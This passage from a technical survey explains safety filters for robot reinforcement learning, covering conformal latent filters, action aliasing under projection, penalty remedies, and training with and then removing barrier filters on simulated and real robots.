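A second simulation used a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The training data contained 3,000 scripted runs, of which 1,286 ended in failure. Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its images, their filter completed the task most often and had far fewer failures than LatentSafe and AcoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures under these changes, but the arm often stalled before finishing the task because UNISafe's disagreement score was high so often. In the car simulation, that score had been too low to stop the car in the slippery zone.

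Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings with each filter under each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. Under normal conditions, every filter rescued a significant number of the failed runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many. When the images arrived ten steps (two thirds of a second) late, the best of the earlier filters rescued half as many runs as the new one. The new filter took about 40 ms per step, compared with 17 to 18 ms for the others.

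The new filter's designers made these comparisons, using the same safety threshold for all four. The hardware runs replayed fixed sequences of actions, so they do not show how well a policy would continue after the filter intervened.

### What feedback can detect in time

Adaptive conformal inference keeps the long-run share of misses close to the target for any sequence of errors, even after conditions change, but only because the radius can grow without limit. A very large radius would almost always include some unsafe state, so the filter would almost never let the policy act. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius at a value calculated from recorded runs. With the cap, the guarantee again requires new runs to resemble the recorded ones. They note that this requirement can fail when the recordings do not include the filter's own recovery actions.

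The guarantee is weak. With the real arm's settings and a run of 150 steps, or ten seconds, it gives at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 56% of steps. Those steps can all come just before a failure. The theorem also covers only the distance between latent states, so the learned safety value could be wrong even when the prediction is exact. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

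Feedback also reveals only errors that affect the actions the machine has taken. The slippery zone changed ordinary driving, so the error appeared at once. Weak brakes would be harder to detect. While the cart coasts towards the wall at 8 m/s, its motion matches the prediction exactly, however worn the brakes are. The error appears only once the filter brakes, and by then, as in the earlier example, the cart may be unable to stop.

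The cart could test its brakes for a tenth of a second while the wall is still 30 m away. This would safely reveal worn brakes, but not a patch of oil just in front of the wall.

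## How the filter changes the learned policy

A filter changes which states a policy visits and which rewards it collects. The effect on the learned policy depends on whether the filter is on during training and how the learning algorithm accounts for it.

### Three ways to combine a filter with training

The simplest arrangement is to train the policy without a filter, usually in a simulator, and add the filter when the policy moves to the real machine. The filter then never corrects the policy's actions during training.

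Alternatively, the engineer can switch the filter on during training and treat it as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action, and the learning algorithm records the resulting state and reward as if the machine had executed that action. This works with any standard algorithm.

The filter can also be the last layer of the policy, as in Dalal and colleagues' work. The algorithm then calculates how the executed action would change if the proposed action changed, and uses this to update the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with treating the filter as part of the environment.

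### Adding the filter afterwards

A filter added after training can take the machine to states that were not covered in training. Suppose a policy has learned to drive the cart at 8 m/s until it is 8 m from the wall and then brake fully. The barrier filter with $\kappa=1$ starts to slow the cart at 16 m, so at 8 m it is moving at only about 6.5 m/s. Training did not include this combination of distance and speed, so the policy may propose poor actions there.

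The problem is worse for policies trained by imitation, which learn to copy demonstrations. Suppose a robot arm has learned to carry a cup from demonstrations that all stayed within 2 cm of one path. A person reaches across the path, and the filter moves the arm 10 cm sideways. No demonstration shows what to do from there. The policy's next proposed action may take the arm even further from the path, and the filter corrects that action only if it is unsafe.

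One way to avoid this is path-consistent filtering, which changes the arm's speed but not its path. This suits diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of future actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The sequence defines a path, and the filter can brake the arm along it until the person's hand has gone. The arm then continues from a position that the demonstrations cover. If the obstacle stays where it is, braking alone would leave the arm stopped forever.

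### Different proposals with the same result

If the filter is on during training, the policy can learn from the filter's effects, but it loses some information about its own proposals. Suppose an action must not exceed 1. If the policy proposes 2 or 5, the filter executes 1 in both cases, and the machine reaches the same state and earns the same reward, so the policy can't learn from them which proposal was closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

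When there are several controls, projection moves an unsafe action perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set, so all the unsafe proposals on the same perpendicular line lead to the same executed action. At a corner, a whole region of proposals leads to the same action. For example, if neither of two controls may exceed 1, the filter turns every proposal in which both exceed 1 into $(1,\,1)$.

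Aliasing does little harm if 1 is the best safe action and the filter stays on. But if the best action is 0.5, a policy that proposes 5 may never learn it. Changing the proposal to 4.9 or 5.1 doesn't change the reward, so the algorithm gets no information about whether to raise or lower the proposal.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter corrects an action. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of correction, the policy loses 0.1 for proposing 2 and 0.4 for proposing 5, so it can learn that 2 is closer to the limit. Markgraf and colleagues use the squared size of the correction instead, so the same factor gives penalties of 0.1 and 1.6.

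According to Markgraf and colleagues, earlier work found that penalties proportional to the correction often gave better results than a constant penalty or none. Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig confirmed this on a real quadrotor in *Safety Filtering While Training*.

In theory, the penalty need not reduce the task reward. A policy that proposes 1 instead of 5 leads to the same executed action and avoids the penalty. But during training, algorithms usually add random noise to the proposals, so proposals centered on 1 will often exceed it. A large penalty can then teach the policy to stay well below the limit, even if the best action is 1.

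### The part of the gradient that vanishes

If the filter is part of the policy, the effect of aliasing can be calculated exactly. For a single linear limit $g^\top a\le b$ and an unsafe proposal $u$, the linear layer's closed-form correction becomes

$$a_{\text{exec}}=u-\frac{g^\top u-b}{g^\top g}\,g.$$

The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how each component of the executed action changes with each component of the proposal. Differentiating the formula gives

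$$J=I-\frac{g\,g^\top}{g^\top g},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying $J$ by $g$ gives $g-g=0$, so a change in the proposal at right angles to the boundary has no effect on the executed action. A change parallel to the boundary passes through in full.

The algorithm multiplies $J$ by the critic's gradient, which shows how the expected return would change with the executed action. (The critic here estimates the return, not the risk.) In the earlier temperature example, $g=(0.5,\,0.2)$ and

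$$J\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.138&-0.345\\-0.345&0.862\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose turning down the first control would raise the return, so the critic's gradient is $(-1,\,0)$. The gradient that reaches the proposal is then $(-0.138,\,0.345)$. Following it changes the predicted temperature by $0.5\times(-0.138)+0.2\times0.345=0$, so the proposal moves parallel to the limit and stays equally far beyond it.

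With only one control, the Jacobian is zero, so no gradient reaches the policy. The same happens with two controls at a corner where two limits are active. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a navigation task in which the policy got stuck at such a corner.

If the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm does not use this Jacobian, and the critic estimates the return for each proposal. A perfect critic would give 2 and 5 the same value, so its gradient would be zero and the same information would be lost. A learned critic is approximate, so its estimate may still slope beyond the limit. Markgraf and colleagues argue that this slope can help the policy return to the safe set, though it is not guaranteed to point the right way. When the filter is part of the policy, the gradient is lost regardless of the critic's accuracy.

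### When the two arrangements are equivalent

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best possible return is the same whether the algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. They assume that the safe action set is never empty and is convex, so that every proposed action has exactly one closest safe action. In both cases, the same proposed action leads to the same executed action, next state and reward. However, the theorem concerns optimal policies, which algorithms rarely find when states and actions are continuous.

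A second result concerns algorithms such as A2C, in which the policy samples its actions at random and the critic estimates only the value of states. These algorithms make identical updates whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment, provided training starts from the same parameters. They evaluate each proposed action by the rewards and states that follow it, which are the same in both cases.

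This proof relies on *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020). A2C uses the probability density of the chosen action, but projection concentrates probability on the boundary of the safe set. For example, if the policy draws from a normal distribution centred on the limit, the executed action equals the limit half of the time and has no ordinary density there. Gros and colleagues showed that the algorithm can use the density of the action originally proposed and still get the correct gradient on average.

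According to Krasowski and colleagues, Gros and colleagues also found that Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, needs no change if it records the proposed action with the reward that followed. For methods that adjust the policy by its gradient, Gros and colleagues argued that stable learning requires including the projection in the gradient. Krasowski and colleagues considered it unclear whether this is necessary in practice or whether a penalty is enough. In Markgraf and colleagues' analysis, including the projection makes no difference for A2C but does for TD3, whose policy always proposes the same action in a given state and whose critic takes the action as an input. The analysis does not cover PPO or SAC.

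### Restoring the missing gradient

When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward is not enough, because the filter's Jacobian still removes part of the critic's gradient. The policy needs a training signal about the correction that does not pass through this Jacobian.

One option is to add the squared distance between the proposal and the executed action to the policy's training loss. For a proposal of 5 and a limit of 1, this term pulls the proposal down towards 1. It has no effect inside the safe set, so it cannot pull the proposal further down to 0.5. It also penalizes only the current correction, not later ones that the action will make necessary.

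Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the discounted sum of all future penalties. If $u$ is the proposal in state $s$, and $s'$ and $u'$ are the next state and proposal, its training target is

$$w\,\|u-a_{\text{exec}}\|^2+\gamma\,Q_{\text{pen}}(s',u'),$$

where $w$ sets the size of the penalty. The algorithm lowers this estimate by changing the proposal directly, without going through the projection. Safe actions can also have different values if some of them lead to more corrections later, so the penalty critic can move the proposal into the interior of the safe set.

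According to Markgraf and colleagues, OptLayer updates the policy twice, first on the proposed action, with a penalty, and then on the safe action that the layer executed. In the example, the first update discourages the policy from proposing 5, and the second trains it on the result of the machine executing 1.

### Testing the remedies

Markgraf and colleagues compared the arrangements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor in a vertical plane, navigating around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each method seven times. The table shows the average returns for TD3, where higher (less negative) is better. For each method with a remedy, it shows the best result among four values of $w$ from 0.1 to 2.

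| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Making the filter part of the policy without a remedy gave clearly worse results on every task except the pendulum. Several of these training runs did not converge, which fits the prediction that the lost gradient does more harm in this arrangement.

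Both remedies improved the returns on all four tasks. The distance loss did best in navigation, where an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal, so the best safe action is usually on the boundary, where this loss pushes the policy. The penalty critic did better on the other tasks, where the best action is often in the interior. In statistical tests, at least one of the remedies always matched or beat the penalty added to the environment's reward.

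The results varied widely between runs, and the comparison favours the methods with a remedy because the best of four weights was chosen after the test. Differentiating through the filter also made training take 3.6 times as long for the navigation task and about 12 times as long for the quadrotor and the building.

The size of the reward penalty strongly affected the results. With the filter in the environment and $w=2$, the average number of corrections on the quadrotor fell from 194 to 46, and the return improved. On the pendulum, where the average without a penalty was only 0.01, the same weight removed every correction, but the return fell from −11.5 to −45.5.

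With A2C, the two arrangements gave identical returns on all four tasks, as expected from the proof. For the pendulum, this return was −177, and a reward penalty raised it to −24.6 at the best weight. But in the navigation task, the penalty lowered the return at every weight. At $w=2$, the return fell from −19.5 to −56.1 and the number of corrections rose from 57 to 100, so penalizing corrections does not always make them rarer. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty in this task to balancing safety against performance.

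### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of correcting actions on a pendulum and a planar quadrotor, using five versions of common learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three relied on the same set of recoverable states, calculated in advance for bounded disturbances, and none allowed a violation. The unfiltered policies still violated the limits on the quadrotor task at the end of training.

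Action replacement, which swapped each unsafe proposed action for a random safe one, earned a higher average reward on the quadrotor than projection or masking. It also intervened much less often than projection. Masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor.

Aliasing may explain why replacement does better. With projection, a policy that always proposes 5 always gets 1, which may be a fairly good action. With random replacement, the same policy gets a different safe action each time, and the average reward of these actions is usually lower than that of the best safe action. The policy can therefore usually get more reward by proposing a good safe action itself. Random replacement also explores the whole safe set, whereas projection concentrates exploration on its boundary.

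Krasowski and colleagues report two further problems with projection. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so the method needed a fallback. Repeatedly moving the action to the boundary also tended to leave few safe actions at the next step, as in the first cart example.

They also varied what the algorithm records after a correction: the proposal, the proposal with a penalty, the executed action, or both the penalised proposal and the executed action. Recording only the penalised proposal gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Its average reward was higher than that of the unfiltered policies. A constant penalty for each intervention was enough to improve the results.

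Recording the executed action helped with projection but made replacement worse. The harm was clearest with PPO. PPO assumes its training data come from the current policy, but a random substitute may be an action the policy would almost never choose. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording the penalised proposal where possible, and the executed action only for algorithms that can learn from another policy's data.

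Both tasks reward the machine for staying near a safe steady state, so the policy gains little by working close to a limit. The ranking may differ for tasks such as racing or navigation, where the best actions are often at the limit.

### Training with a filter and then removing it

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a barrier filter during training, aiming to run the robot without it afterwards. They do this because a humanoid robot's limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own state make a filter hard to run.

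During training, the filter corrects each unsafe proposal with the closed-form solution, and the policy receives the additional reward

$$\min\left(0,\;\nabla h^\top u+\kappa h\right)+\exp\left(-\frac{\|u-a_{\text{exec}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)-1.$$

The formula assumes that the action $u$ sets the robot's velocity. The first term is negative if the proposal breaks the barrier condition, and becomes more negative as the violation grows. The exponential part penalises the correction but never falls below −1. In the example with a limit of 1 and $\sigma=0.5$, it gives about −0.98 for a proposal of 2 and −1.00 for a proposal of 5, so it barely distinguishes them, whereas the first term gives −1 and −4.

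Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The starting point, goal and obstacles were random, but the robot always started in a safe state, a precaution they took from Bejarano and colleagues. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal in 1,000 test environments.

| Used in training | Success with filter in test | Success without filter in test |
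|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Additional reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and additional reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter did very well while the filter was on, but with the filter off it did worse than a policy trained without one. During training, the filtered policy could propose driving into an obstacle without consequences, because the filter always changed the action.

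The additional reward accounts for most of the safe behaviour that remained without the filter. Policies trained with this reward succeeded in about 92% of environments whether or not the filter had been on during training, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance. The filter helped mainly during training, by preventing violations and speeding up learning.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with random disturbances to the robot's velocity, with a standard deviation of 20% of its top speed. When tested without a filter, the policy trained with both parts succeeded in 91.7% of environments, and the policy trained with only the reward succeeded in 87.6%. Training with the filter may therefore help more when the dynamics are uncertain. When tested with the filter, the policy trained with both parts still succeeded in 99.0% of environments.

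Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy can run without a filter, but removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3% in the test without disturbances and from 1.0% to 8.3% in the test with them.

Yang and colleagues also trained policies for a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, using simplified models for the barriers. For obstacle avoidance, the model represented the robot as a disc that moves at a chosen velocity. For stairs, it included only the position of the swinging foot, which had to stay clear of the next step's vertical face. The robot operated without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when the commanded velocity would have taken it into them, and it climbed steps 30 cm high without cameras or other sensors to detect them. When its policy had been trained without the filter and the additional reward, the robot caught its feet on these steps and stumbled.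 They do not report how many attempts the humanoid made or how many succeeded.
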